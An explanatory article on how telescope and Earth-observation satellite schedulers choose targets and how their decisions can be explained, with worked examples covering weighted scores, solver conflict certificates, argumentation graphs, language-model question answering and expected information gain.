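The version now running uses rewards instead of costs, so it chooses the option with the highest total. Its three main basis functions favour deep images, short moves and even coverage of the sky. Others act as masks. According to Rubin Observatory's *Scheduler Overview*, a mask gives forbidden parts of the sky a value of minus infinity, which no reward can outweigh.

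The scheduler also sorts its observing programmes into tiers, about ten for the full survey. A programme in a higher tier always goes first if it has anything feasible to observe, and scores decide only between programmes in the same tier. A field with an excellent score can therefore lose to a mediocre one from a higher tier, and an operator could not explain the choice by comparing the two scores.

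### Tuning the weights in simulation

Naghib and colleagues tried two ways of setting the weights. The first was reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to rewards. All five weights started at 5. After each simulated pointing, the program received a reward, which was higher for shorter moves and for views through less air. It then adjusted the weights so that its estimates better matched the rewards. The weights settled after about 3,000 decisions, which took 40 minutes on a personal computer.

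The second goal was to make as many observations as possible over ten simulated nights. This time the program tested 50 sets of weights at a time, running each through all ten nights and using the results to produce the next 50 sets. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all of them does not change the ranking. The table therefore scales both resulting sets of weights so that travel time has a weight of 1.

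| Cost | Short moves and less air | Most observations |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Need for a repeat visit that night | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| Existing coverage | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Relative image quality | 0.93 | 1.34 |
| Distance from the meridian | 0.14 | 3.04 |

The meridian weight is about 22 times as large in the second column as in the first, although both goals sound like reasonable descriptions of an efficient telescope. Whoever writes the goal greatly influences where the telescope points, even without setting any weights directly.

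To plan the real survey, the observatory has produced more than 1,000 simulated surveys since 2018, using the same scheduling code that runs the telescope. A standing committee compares them and collects opinions from astronomers, and the observatory's director makes the final decision. The committee considers hundreds of measures, according to Bianco (2026) in *Survey Cadence Optimization Committee's Survey Start Recommendations*. The measures cover aims as different as finding supernovae and working out the shapes of asteroids.

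The simulations are fairly accurate. When Jones and colleagues simulated only the periods when a 2025 trial survey was running, they reproduced the number of visits to within roughly 10%.

### Splitting a real score with schedview

Staff can inspect the scheduler's totals with a set of tools called schedview. Rubin Observatory describes two dashboards. One shows the value of every basis function and the reward of every programme at a chosen moment. The other simulates the coming night so staff can spot odd behaviour before it wastes telescope time.

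For each programme, schedview can produce a table with one row per basis function. Rubin Observatory's *Source code for schedview.compute.survey* lists the columns, which include whether the function allows any observation, its highest value, its weight, and the highest total after adding it to the sum. Another column gives the area of sky still available at each step, so a sudden drop shows which mask removed a region.

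This table is easy to misread because the highest values may come from different parts of the sky. In the four-site example, the highest values are 0.9 for priority (the fire), 0.9 for clear sky (the farm) and 1.0 for time since the last look (the forest). Their weighted sum is 0.92, but no site scores more than 0.63. To explain why the telescope chose one field over another, staff need the values at those two fields, which they can read from schedview's maps of each basis function across the sky.

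If the telescope doesn't observe something that staff expected, Rubin Observatory's *Troubleshooting the Scheduling Algorithm* tells them to load a snapshot, a saved copy of the scheduler and the conditions it received. They first check whether any basis function has ruled the programme out. The function's name usually shows why. In the guide's example of 236 programmes, one field was unavailable because it was still below the horizon. If every function permits the observation and it still doesn't happen, staff then map the functions' values.

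Snapshots allow the same kind of replay as AEGIS's images and settings, and they have helped explain unexpected behavior. Early in commissioning, the telescope finished a sequence of images and turned to an unrelated field when it should have stayed to repeat the sequence. Jones and colleagues traced this to the travel-time function, which staff had to set up separately for each filter and had not set up for the last filter in the sequence. A breakdown lists only the terms in the sum, so someone has to notice that one is missing. Finding the cause took several hours, partly because the system was saving only every other snapshot. It now saves all of them.

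In another case, the scheduler requested images in several filters but the telescope took them in only two. The scores could explain the request but not the missing images, which separate control software had rejected under a limit on filter changes. A third case, in which the telescope did not respond to an urgent alert, was quickly explained. The mask had excluded the target, as intended, because it was within 30 degrees of the Moon, where bright light could trip the camera's voltage supply and stop work for more than half an hour.

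### Where a breakdown misleads

Naghib and colleagues describe their scheduler as simple to interpret, and it is easier to interpret than a neural network. But even an exact breakdown of its weighted score can mislead an operator about why the telescope pointed where it did.

Overlapping features are one cause. Suppose the satellite's operators add a fourth feature, expected image sharpness, with a weight of 0.1, and its value equals the chance of clear sky at every site. The fire now scores 0.04 less than the harbour. The breakdown shows a loss of 0.09 for cloud and 0.03 for sharpness, but both losses are due to cloud. Together they lower the fire's score by 0.12 relative to the harbour's, which outweighs the fire's advantage in priority.

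The counterfactual is also wrong. If the operator raises the clear-sky chance without changing sharpness, the fire appears to need a chance above 0.53. In reality, sharpness would rise too, so any chance above 0.50 would be enough.

Naghib and colleagues warn against redundant features for this reason. They combine the time for turning the telescope, moving the dome and changing the filter into one feature, because separate features would make it harder to trace a decision to its causes. Two of the five costs still partly favour the same fields, because fields near the meridian tend to give better images. The weight of 3.04 therefore doesn't mean that astronomers care three times as much about the meridian as about travel time.

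A feature with a larger weight doesn't always have more influence on the choice, even when features don't overlap, because some features vary more than others. Rubin Observatory's *Example Scheduler* has default weights of 6 for image depth, 3 for short moves, 3 for keeping the same filter, 1.5 for even coverage and −20 for returning to the same patch too soon. Jones and colleagues illustrate a moment when the depth function varies by about 1.4 across the sky and the coverage function by about 16.5. With the example weights, depth could change the total by about 8.5 points and coverage by about 25, so coverage would usually have more influence, even though its weight is a quarter of depth's.

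It is also hard to justify a weight of 6 over 5. Rubin Observatory's only justification for the example's defaults is that the balance "has worked reasonably" in simulations of one type of observing. Such small differences can change what gets observed. If the satellite's operators raised the weight on priority by 0.05 and lowered the weight on time since the last look by the same amount, the fire would score 0.630 and the harbour 0.625, and the satellite would photograph the fire. I doubt that anyone could give a principled reason for choosing 0.50 over 0.55.

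The operators can run both sets of weights through a year of simulated passes and compare the results, so nobody has to choose the weights on principle alone.

The Rubin committee uses simulations in this way. Its latest plan performed worse than earlier ones on many measures. Bianco reports a further simulation that kept the new strategy but restored the observing time that earlier plans had assumed. Most measures then improved, so the losses came from the extra time set aside for maintenance, engineering and faults rather than from the new strategy. This is good evidence for a strategy as a whole, but it doesn't show that the weights led to the right choice at a particular moment.

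### Effects that build up over many choices

Some of the scheduler's odd behaviour has appeared only over many observations. Rubin Observatory's *Updates to the baseline* describes a bug that made simulated surveys briefly stop taking images in the u band, the bluest of the six filters, after the first year. Fixing it raised the number of u-band visits by about 15%. In other simulations, a programme that searches for asteroids near the Sun returned to a single field more than ten or twenty times in one twilight. The developers stopped this by making the programme skip observations when the Moon was close to its target area.

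A score breakdown for any one of those twilight visits could have looked normal, since that field may have been the best available each time. The problem was the repetition, which is visible only in a list of visits.

Something similar happened on the real telescope in November 2025, after a possible detection of gravitational waves (ripples in space from events such as colliding stars). The source could have been anywhere in a huge area of sky. The scheduler started to cover it, but parts of the area set below the horizon before the telescope came back to photograph them in other filters. Jones and colleagues report that the scheduler now divides such areas into smaller chunks, ordered to make it more likely to finish before any part sets.

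Long-term effects can also be deliberate. Under one plan for later years, the survey will alternate between bands of sky, so a field might get about 145 visits in an active season and 20 in an inactive one. If an astronomer asked why the telescope had skipped a field, it would be more useful to explain that the committee had chosen to concentrate on another band that year than to say that the field's coverage score was low that night.

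To measure such effects, the observatory's staff need to compare whole surveys. Rubin Observatory's *Architecture for Scheduler and Observing Progress Monitoring Software* proposes running two simulations for each reporting period, both to the end of the ten-year survey. One starts from the visits the telescope actually made during the period, and the other from the visits it would have made under standard conditions. The difference between the results shows how much that period has changed the final survey.

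### Automatic follow-up of supernovae

Rubin's images also supply targets for other telescopes. Software compares each new image with an older one of the same part of the sky and issues an alert if anything has moved or changed in brightness. Space Daily's *A camera the size of a small car, sitting on a mountain* (2026) gives a maximum of seven million alerts a night. Even if only one in 10,000 deserved a closer look, that would be 700 targets a night, so software has to do most of the choosing.

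BTSbot already does this for a smaller survey, the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF) in California. ZTF finds objects that suddenly brighten, and the Bright Transient Survey aims to get a spectrum of every bright one outside our galaxy. A spectrum splits an object's light by wavelength and shows what kind of object it is, such as a particular type of supernova. People used to look through candidates every day to pick the targets.

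BTSbot (Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues, 2023) is a neural network that uses the images of each detection and 14 measured features to give a single score for how likely it is to be a bright transient. It automatically requests follow-up observations of new candidates. BTSbot found 99% of the bright transients, compared with 95% for the human scanners, and identified them 7.4 hours sooner on average.

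The 99% figure is BTSbot's completeness, the share of genuine targets it found. Purity is the share of its picks that were genuine, and the two can differ widely. If there were 100 real supernovae and the system requested spectra of 99 of them plus 33 other objects, its completeness would be 99% and its purity 75%. A system that requested a spectrum of everything would have perfect completeness but waste most of the telescope time. Operators need both figures to decide how high a score must be to trigger a request.

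Unlike Rubin's reward, BTSbot's score doesn't split into weighted parts. An astronomer can see the images and features that went into it, but can't look up how many points each one contributed. The main reason to trust the system is its record on objects that astronomers have since identified.

### Artefacts among the anomalies

BTSbot looks for a known kind of object. Searching for something new is harder, because a fault in the data can look more unusual than any real object. In *Anomaly detection in the Zwicky Transient Facility DR3*, Malanchev, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues (2020) ran four algorithms on measurements of more than 2.25 million ZTF objects. The algorithms picked out 277 outliers, and an expert examined each one.

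| What the expert found | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False signals | 188 | 68% |
| Objects that others had already reported | 66 | 24% |
| Objects in no catalogue | 23 | 8% |

Some of the false signals came from the software that subtracts one image from another. Others appeared when a known asteroid passed in front of a star, which made the star seem to change. The algorithms worked as designed, since these measurements were unusual, but they could not distinguish a strange star from a flawed image.

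In this search, the artefacts took up some of an expert's time. If a telescope had automatically followed up all 277 outliers, it would have used about two-thirds of its observations on false signals. A scheduler that adds a weighted bonus for novelty runs the same risk, and a breakdown of the score would show only that the target had received a large bonus. The operator would still have to look at the original image to find out why.

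Rubin's alerts depend on where its scheduler has already pointed, because they come from comparing a new image with an older one, called a template. Each template combines several exposures, and Bianco explains that one made from fewer than five would have gaps. The observatory has therefore added a tier that collects template images when the air is steady. Until a patch of sky has a usable template, a supernova there can't trigger an alert in the usual way, so systems like BTSbot can't score it.

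## Explaining schedules for Earth-observation satellites

Rubin's scheduler mainly decides where to point next. Satellite operators usually plan many hours ahead, so they may leave out a site that scores well by itself because it fits badly with the rest of the plan.

Operators also routinely refuse requests. *Satellite Scheduling Problems*, by Ferrari, Cordeau and colleagues, describes satellite imaging as oversubscribed, meaning that customers request far more pictures than the satellites can take. Operators need a way to explain to each customer they turn down why the rest of the plan left no room for that customer's request.

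### How a solver builds the schedule

In Khan's model, a schedule is a long list of yes-or-no decisions, each written as 1 or 0. Two kinds of decision matter most:

- x(r, p) is 1 if a satellite photographs request r during pass p
- d(q) is 1 if a satellite sends data to the ground during contact q

A pass is a period when the satellite can photograph the target, so a satellite that never comes within sight of the target has no passes in the list. Before the calculation starts, the software deletes any pass that comes after the request's deadline or has forecast cloud cover above a set limit.

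A program called a solver then looks for the 1s and 0s that give the schedule the highest total value. In simplified form, the total is

Σ v(r) × x(r, p) × [1 − μ × cloud(p) − η × delay(p)] − λ × Σ d(q)

Here v(r) is the value of the request, which rises with its priority. The forecast cloud cover is cloud(p), and delay(p) measures how long the data would wait for a ground contact. The weights μ, η and λ set how much cloud, delay and extra ground contacts count against a schedule. For example, if μ is 0.5, a forecast of 40% cloud reduces the value of a picture by a fifth.

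The solver has to respect four main constraints:

- The satellites photograph each request at most once, so the x values for all its passes add up to no more than 1.
- If a satellite can't turn from pass i to pass j in time, it can use only one of them: x(r, i) + x(s, j) ≤ 1.
- Every picture needs a later ground contact: x(r, p) ≤ Σ d(q), counting only that satellite's contacts after pass p. If there are none, the right-hand side is 0 and the satellite can't take the picture.
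- The data on board, which grows with each picture and shrinks with each download, must stay between zero and the storage capacity at every step.

The turning constraint depends on a formula for how long the satellite takes to turn. For the standard satellite in *EOS-Bench*, a turn of g degrees takes 10 + g/2 seconds if g is between 30 and 60, so a 45-degree turn takes 32.5 seconds. If two sites that need such a turn come into view 20 seconds apart, the satellite might be unable to photograph both. Many satellites can also tilt forwards and backwards, which lets them photograph a site before or after flying over it. Ferrari and colleagues point out that this gives the scheduler more choice but makes the scheduling problem harder.

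The solver can rule out many schedules without trying each one. If it can show that every schedule containing a certain pair of pictures is worth less than one it has already found, it discards all those schedules. A solver that finishes has proved that no better schedule exists under the model. If it runs out of time first, the operator gets the best schedule found so far, which may not be the best possible.

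### Four sites and one slow turn

The four-site example is small enough to solve by hand. The sites keep their earlier scores and the satellite can still take two pictures. But suppose the farm and the harbour are now so close together along its path that it can't turn from one to the other in time. The solver has to maximise

0.59A + 0.63B + 0.60C + 0.54D

where each letter is 1 if the plan includes that site and 0 if it doesn't. The constraints are A + B + C + D ≤ 2 and B + C ≤ 1.

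| Pair | Total | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Farm and harbour (B, C) | 1.23 | No, the turn takes too long |
| Fire and farm (A, B) | 1.22 | Yes |
| Fire and harbour (A, C) | 1.19 | Yes |
| Farm and forest (B, D) | 1.17 | Yes |
| Harbour and forest (C, D) | 1.14 | Yes |
| Fire and forest (A, D) | 1.13 | Yes |

The farm and the harbour won before, but the solver now chooses the farm and the fire. An operator may find this odd, because the harbour scores 0.60 and the fire only 0.59. The solver chooses the fire because the farm has the highest score and can share a plan with the fire but not with the harbour. Splitting the fire and harbour scores into their parts, as schedview does for Rubin, would not show this, since the harbour would still score higher.

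### Forcing the missing picture in

To explain why a request was refused, Khan adds a constraint that the schedule must include it and runs the solver again. If such a schedule exists, the explanation lists the requests that dropped out and the value lost. Requiring the harbour produces a schedule with the fire and the harbour, worth 1.19. The harbour replaces the farm, which lowers the schedule's value by 0.03.

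The method also checks whether each displaced request had to be dropped. It requires the schedule to contain both the harbour and the farm, finds that this is impossible, and keeps the farm on the list. Without this check, an explanation could list a picture as displaced by the harbour when the satellite could have taken both.

To explain why a scheduled picture was chosen over a rival, the software removes the scheduled picture, forces in the rival and finds the best remaining plan. If the operator asks why the satellite will photograph the fire and not the harbour, that plan is the harbour and the forest. Its value is 1.14, which is 0.08 lower than the original schedule's. The loss is larger than the 0.03 above because there the solver could drop any picture to make room for the harbour, whereas here it must drop the fire. An operator who quotes either figure should check whether the software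 was required to drop the fire.

### When no schedule can include the request

Sometimes the solver finds no schedule that includes the refused request. The model may contain hundreds of constraints, most of them unrelated to the refusal. Khan's software removes the constraints one at a time and puts one back only if the request becomes possible without it.

Suppose the satellite passes the harbour twice in a day. The morning pass comes when its storage is full, and the evening pass comes after its last ground contact. The software might work through the constraints like this:

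| Constraint removed | Can the satellite now deliver the harbour picture? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turning time between farm and harbour | No | Stays out |
| Ground contact needed after the evening pass | Yes, from the evening pass | Goes back |
| Storage limit on the morning pass | Yes, from the morning pass | Goes back |
| Battery limit | No | Stays out |

The remaining constraints form a minimal conflict, which means that they cannot all be satisfied together with the request, but dropping any one of them would allow the rest to be. Here they are the missing ground contact and the full storage. Each blocks one of the two passes, so it takes both to rule out observing the harbour.

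Solvers identify constraints by number, which doesn't help an operator, so Khan labels every constraint with one of eight categories, such as storage, downlink or deadline. The software uses these labels to describe the conflict in a sentence. He calls the result a certificate, because anyone with the model can check it by running the solver. Another program may reword a certificate but must not add claims to it.

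### The cheapest change

A minimal conflict shows what stands in the way, but an operator also wants to know what to do about it. Khan lists settings that operators can change, such as the cloud limit, the storage reserve, the priority of a request and the number of ground contacts. Each change has a cost, which is low for accepting a slightly cloudier picture and high for booking another ground station. The software then looks for the changes Δ that

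minimise Σ cost(Δ), provided that a schedule including the request exists

The software might recommend raising the cloud limit for one pass from 20% to 28%, or adding a ground contact between 14:00 and 14:12. Before recommending a change, it solves the complete schedule again to confirm that the change works.

The harbour in the four-site example shows why this last step matters. These are the results of three plausible changes:

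- Allowing a third picture gives the fire, the farm and the forest, worth 1.76. The harbour is still missing, because it still can't share a plan with the farm.
- Turning faster gives the farm and the harbour, worth 1.23. The satellite gets the harbour but no longer photographs the suspected fire.
- Raising the harbour's priority from 0.70 to anything above 0.76 gives the fire and the harbour, and drops the farm.

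The example also shows a gap in the formula. It requires only that some schedule include the request, which is already true of the harbour, so the smallest change that satisfies it is no change at all. The formula works for impossible requests. For a request that lost out to others, the software would have to find a change that puts it in the best schedule, which is harder to calculate. Khan seems to intend this, since his list of settings includes raising a request's priority to make it more competitive.

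### Khan's test

Khan tested the method on three radar satellites, using their real orbits, with ten requests over 12 hours. He chose the conditions to make most requests fail. The only ground station was on Svalbard, in the Arctic, and two of the satellites never flew far enough north to reach it. Each satellite started with 1.6 gigabytes of free storage, less than the 1.8 gigabytes needed for each picture.

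The solver scheduled one request. Two more were possible but were left out in favor of higher-priority requests, and seven were impossible. The certificates for those seven listed 15 constraints in total, at most three per request. Checks confirmed that all 15 were genuine, correctly labeled and necessary to their conflicts, and that the constraints in each certificate were together enough to rule out the request. When Khan made a change based on each certificate, such as adding storage or a ground contact, all seven requests became possible.

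The first of these results is weak evidence that certificates are useful because, as Khan acknowledges, the deletion procedure guarantees that a certificate will pass the checks if the software has no bugs. The seven successful changes are better evidence, though he picked them to match the type of constraint and did not test the search for the cheapest change.

He also built a comparison method to represent tools that explain a finished schedule without access to the solver. For a refused request, it finds the possible pass with the fewest obstacles and reports those obstacles.

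| Requests | Cause in the certificate | Cause from the comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full storage | Full storage and no ground contact |
| 3 | Full storage and no ground contact | No ground contact |
| 2 | One type of constraint | The same one |

In two of the seven cases, the comparison method identified something that was not a cause. An operator who relied on that result might pay for another ground contact and still not get the picture. In each of the three cases with joint causes, the method found only one of the causes.

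Naming a false cause seems worse than missing a joint one, although Khan considers the missed joint causes more serious. He warns that such incomplete explanations lead to corrections that have no effect, but he also reports that removing either constraint makes those three requests possible. An operator who was told only about the missing ground contact could therefore add a contact and get the picture, but would lose the chance to choose an easier fix, such as freeing 0.2 gigabytes on the third satellite.

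The design of the comparison also favours the certificates. Khan wrote the rival method himself and took the certificates as the correct answers, so no method could have scored higher than his. A tool that listed every pass and its obstacle would probably have shown both causes in the three joint cases. Khan argues, correctly, that it still could not prove both were necessary, but an operator might not need that proof. The results also come from a single constructed case, in which storage and ground contacts caused nearly all the problems.

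In the ten-request test, the solver built the schedule in 6 milliseconds and the software produced all seven certificates in 440 milliseconds. In larger tests with ten satellites and five ground stations, the time per certificate rose from 0.18 seconds for 25 requests to 11.3 seconds for 200. Explaining every impossible request in the largest case took 14 minutes, although the solver built each schedule in at most 0.21 seconds. An operator asking about one picture can wait 11 seconds, but explaining every refusal each time the plan changes would require several computers working in parallel. This is easy to arrange because the certificates are independent of each other.

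### More than one minimal conflict

A request can have several minimal conflicts, but the deletion procedure finds only one. Suppose the battery is also too low for the harbour's evening pass. Either the low battery or the missing ground contact is now enough to block that pass, and the full storage still blocks the morning pass. The request therefore has two minimal conflicts, one consisting of storage and ground contact and the other of storage and battery.

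The order of deletion determines which conflict the operator sees. If the software removes the ground-contact constraint first, the request is still impossible because of the battery, so the software leaves ground contact out. The final certificate then lists only storage and battery. If the operator responds by saving battery power, the harbour request will still be blocked, because the satellite has no ground contact after the evening pass. Freeing some storage would have worked, since storage is part of both conflicts.

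The certificate in this example passes all of Khan's checks on its constraints. His final step, solving the full schedule again after a proposed change, would catch the mistake. His stability test might miss it. He got the same explanations with eight different random seeds for the solver, but he doesn't report trying a different order of deletion.

Minimal conflicts can also differ in size. One might involve two constraints and another seven, even though neither contains any unnecessary ones. Gamba and Bogaerts (2023), in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, developed a way to find an explanation that is provably the best by a chosen measure. *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (2021) describes software that explains logic puzzles by selecting conflicts with few constraints, because people find them easier to interpret. Satellite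 operators might prefer a conflict that contains at least one constraint they can change, even if it is larger.

### Schedulers that settle for a good plan

Khan's figure for the value lost assumes that the original schedule was the best possible, which many working schedulers can't guarantee. Squillaci, Roussel and Pralet, in *Parallel Scheduling of Complex Requests for a Constellation of Earth Observing*, studied a planned system of 16 satellites that would have about five minutes to build each plan. A single request can have hundreds of solutions. For example, a request for pictures at four set times of day, with five opportunities around each time, can be met in 5⁴ = 625 ways.

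A general-purpose solver did very well in their experiments, but they note that operational systems usually start with an empty plan and insert requests one by one, because this reliably gives a good plan quickly. *EOS-Bench* similarly uses exact solvers only for cases with up to 20 satellites, although its largest cases have 1,000.

The value lost can be negative when a scheduler inserts requests one by one. Suppose the farm is too close to the fire as well as the harbour. A scheduler that inserts the highest-scoring site that fits chooses the farm first and then the forest, for a total of 1.17. If the operator forces in the harbour, the scheduler adds the fire, for a total of 1.19, so including the refused picture improves the plan by 0.02.

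This means that the operator should probably switch to the better plan, but also that the harbour's value to the plan had nothing to do with why the scheduler refused it. The scheduler refused the harbour because it had already inserted the farm and never revisited that choice. A faithful explanation for this kind of scheduler would have to include the order in which it inserted the requests.

A minimal conflict avoids this problem because a request that no schedule can include remains impossible however the scheduler built its plan. Certificates of impossibility would therefore still work for the system that Squillaci and colleagues describe, given a complete model of its constraints.

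### Argument graphs

Cheyenne Powell and Annalisa Riccardi, at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, have developed tools that explain a finished schedule without using the scheduler's internal workings, so they can also work with schedulers that have no list of constraints to delete.

Computational argumentation represents a decision as a network of points for and against each option. Čyras, Karamlou and colleagues used it to build Schedule Explainer, a tool that tells non-specialists why a schedule is good or bad and suggests improvements. They demonstrated the tool on nurses' rotas. Powell and Riccardi's *Explaining AI Decisions in Autonomous Satellite Scheduling via Computational Argumentation* applied the idea to a satellite whose scheduler had learned by trial and error.

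At each moment the satellite can take a picture, analyse one, send one to the ground or do nothing. Every condition that an action meets supports it, usually with a weight of 1. An unmet condition counts against it, with a weight of −1, or −5 if it makes the action impossible. The scheduler's probability for the action adds further support, and the probabilities of rival actions count as attacks. The total is supposed to show how well justified the action was.

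In one example, the satellite sent down its image of target 4, and the closest alternative was target 7. These are the main figures, rounded:

| Point for or against | Target 4 | Target 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Power available | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mission goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Analysed image ready to send | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ground station within reach | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scheduler's own probability | 0.97 | 0.03 |
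| Attacks from sending other images | −0.03 | −0.97 |
| Attacks from analysing images | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| Total | 4.01 | 2.12 |

Powell and Riccardi conclude that the scheduler's decision was justifiable, but the two targets are identical in power, goal, image and ground station. The whole difference between them comes from the scheduler's own probability, which the method counts twice, as support for the favourite and as an attack on the alternative. The explanation for choosing target 4 is therefore only that the scheduler preferred it. The same is true of their image-analysis example.

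Their third example, about taking a picture, does give a physical reason, namely that the alternative target was not in view. The score is still hard to interpret, because the stated weight for a target out of view is −5 but the calculation uses −1, which gives an impossible picture a positive total of 1.49.

The graph is better at showing which conditions ruled an action out. For instance, an operator can quickly see that a picture failed for lack of light. Powell and Riccardi present three actions from a schedule of 9,000, and each moment required more than 3,500 calculations, so it's not clear how well the method would work for a large group of satellites.

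### Answers from a knowledge graph

The Strathclyde researchers also built a tool that lets operators ask questions in ordinary English. Powell and Riccardi (2023), in *Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs for Explainable Satellite Scheduling*, stored a schedule in a knowledge graph, a database that records things and the relationships between them. The graph included each action and the memory in use, daylight and ground-station access at that time. The language model GPT-3.5 translated the operator's question into a database query, then wrote an answer using the records it returned and a list of the scheduling rules.

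In a test with three questions, the model needed four to eight attempts to write a query that would run for each one. One answer listed sending data as a possible action, but then included the correct explanation that this was impossible because the satellite had no ground contact.

Another answer contained errors that are harder to spot. The operator asked why the satellite was analysing images during a certain period. In the database, the memory in use rose by 1,000 bytes, but the answer described this as an increase in free memory and gave it as a reason why the satellite could continue. The answer also listed daylight and the lack of a ground contact as conditions for analysing images, although the rules mention neither. Powell and Riccardi, who designed the system, judged this explanation correct, so even a system's designers can miss errors in a fluent answer.

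GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably avoid these mistakes. It would still be limited by the database, which records what the satellite did and under what conditions, but not what an alternative schedule would have been worth. The database can show whether a ground station was within reach at a given time. But even an excellent language model would have to guess why the satellite photographed the farm and not the harbour, unless it could run the scheduler again.

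*Generating textual explanations for scheduling systems* (Powell and Riccardi, 2025) also tested how well language models reason about schedules directly, using factory schedules instead of satellite ones. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether two jobs on a machine could swap places. GPT-4 was right 59% of the time and LLaMA-3.1 35%, while random guessing would have scored about 50%. Both models are old, but the method of checking their answers is still useful. An ordinary program calculated whether each change was feasible. An operator would do better to get the answer from that program and use the language model only to put it into words.

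The group has continued to develop these tools. *Question answering over knowledge graphs for explainable satellite scheduling* (2025), a journal article on the same approach, adds question categories and scores the answers for correctness and language. A Strathclyde doctoral thesis from February 2026, *Explainable AI in satellite scheduling*, brings together argumentation, knowledge graphs and language models.

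Khan's approach explains a refusal better than the Strathclyde tools do, because the solver tests each claimed cause before the operator sees it. The Strathclyde tools are easier to question and suit an operator who wants to look up what happened during a pass. The two could be combined by having a language model pass the question to the solver and reword the certificate. Neither Khan's experiment nor the Strathclyde tests had mission operators use the explanations in their work.

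### Faithful to the model

A certificate can be faithful to the model and still mislead an operator if the model is wrong about the world. If the cloud limit is 20% and the forecast is 21%, the software deletes the pass before the solver starts. A report that cloud ruled out the request would then be accurate, even if the sky turned out to be clear.

The constraints can be wrong too. *EOS-Bench* estimates a turn by adding the changes around the satellite's three axes, a cautious simplification that can overstate the time a turn needs. In the four-site example, a certificate might correctly cite the model's turning constraint between the farm and the harbour even though the real satellite could have made the turn. Checking the certificate against the model would not reveal this error, but comparing the formula with the satellite's recorded turns could.

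The values of the requests are the hardest part to check, because often no measurement exists to compare them with. The harbour missed a place in the plan by 0.03, a gap that raising its priority by 0.06 would have closed. If someone had entered that priority as 0.77 instead of 0.70, the solver would have chosen the fire and the harbour. The farm's owner would then have received an equally valid explanation, that including the farm would displace the harbour and reduce the plan's value by 0.005.

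## Choosing the observation expected to be most informative

In the schedulers described so far, people set the value of a picture by entering a priority for the harbour or a weight for the time since the last look. A system can instead calculate how much information each picture is likely to provide, and point the sensor where that amount is highest. The idea comes from statistics. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Dennis Lindley used information theory in 1956 to compare experiments whose only purpose was to gain knowledge. Taking a satellite picture is an experiment in this sense, and choosing where to point the sensor is part of designing it.

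### Belief, entropy and expected information gain

The calculation starts from a belief, which gives a probability to each hypothesis about the target. For the forest, the two hypotheses might be that someone has illegally cleared part of it and that nobody has. Entropy measures how uncertain the belief is, in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the hypotheses. With two hypotheses, even odds give the maximum of 1 bit, odds of 95 to 5 give 0.29 bits, and certainty gives 0.

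When a picture arrives, the system updates the belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of getting that picture if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The information gain is the fall in entropy. Since nobody knows the result in advance, the system averages the gain over all possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe this expected information gain (EIG) in two equivalent ways:

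- EIG = H(hypotheses now) − average H(hypotheses after the result)
- EIG = H(result) − average H(result if the truth were known)

The second form is the unpredictability of the result minus the part that is only noise. The system calculates the EIG of every target, observes the one with the highest, updates its belief and repeats the process.

Calculating how informative a picture is expected to be takes a few lines of arithmetic if the result is yes or no. If the result is a continuous measurement, the software usually has to simulate many results and make a further estimate for each. Rainforth and colleagues' figures imply that, with the basic method, cutting the mean squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much computing.

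### The forest moves from last place to first

Suppose the satellite's sensor raises an alarm when it detects what it is looking for, and is right 90% of the time. Illegal clearing in the forest is 50% likely, so an alarm is as likely as no alarm and the result has an entropy of 1 bit. Even if we knew whether there was clearing, the result would still have 0.47 bits of entropy, because the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. Observing the forest is therefore expected to provide 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information.

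At the harbour, an oil spill is 5% likely. The chance of an alarm is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, so the result has an entropy of 0.584 bits. Subtracting the 0.469 bits due to noise leaves about 0.12 bits of expected information about whether there is a spill. The table adds assumed probabilities for the other two sites.

| Site and hypothesis | Probability now | After an alarm | After no alarm | Expected gain |
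|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, illegal clearing | 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| A, wildfire | 30% | 79% | 5% | 0.46 bits |
| B, crop damage | 10% | 50% | 1% | 0.21 bits |
| C, oil spill | 5% | 32% | 0.6% | 0.12 bits |

The satellite photographs the forest and the suspected fire. The forest ranked last under the weighted score and now ranks first, while the harbour has dropped from second place to last.

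The average information gain is never negative, but a particular result can increase uncertainty. An alarm at the harbour would raise the entropy there from 0.29 bits to 0.91, because a spill that had seemed very unlikely would become a real possibility. An operator therefore shouldn't conclude that taking a picture was a mistake just because it left the system less certain.

### The explanation in the table

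An operator can already answer most questions from the table. The satellite photographed the forest because the two hypotheses were equally likely, and either result would have shifted the odds to nine to one in favour of one of them. A single picture could not have shown for certain which was true, but two alarms in a row would have raised the probability of clearing to 99%. The harbour ranked lower because a spill there was already unlikely.

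Counterfactuals are also easy to find. The harbour would have replaced the fire in the plan if the probability of a spill had been between 30% and 70%. The forest would have dropped out if haze had reduced the sensor's accuracy there below about 76%.

This explanation is faithful because it consists of the numbers the software used to choose, and the software can produce it before the satellite takes the picture. But it doesn't show where the 50% came from. Two credible but contradictory reports could justify a 50% probability of clearing, and so could having no information. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, so operators need to know the source of each starting probability as well as its value.

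### Planning several looks ahead

Choosing observations one at a time ignores how each one affects what can be learned later. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) points out that the best sequence may begin with a measurement that yields a modest information gain but makes larger gains possible afterward.

The standard model for such planning is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available, how the state changes, what each action is likely to show, and a reward. The planner never sees the state directly, so it plans from its belief, b. Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, use negative entropy as the reward, so a more certain belief earns more. In simplified form, the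 value of a belief with t steps left is

V(b, t) = −H(b) + the highest value, over actions a, of Σ Pr(z | a, b) × V(b′, t − 1)

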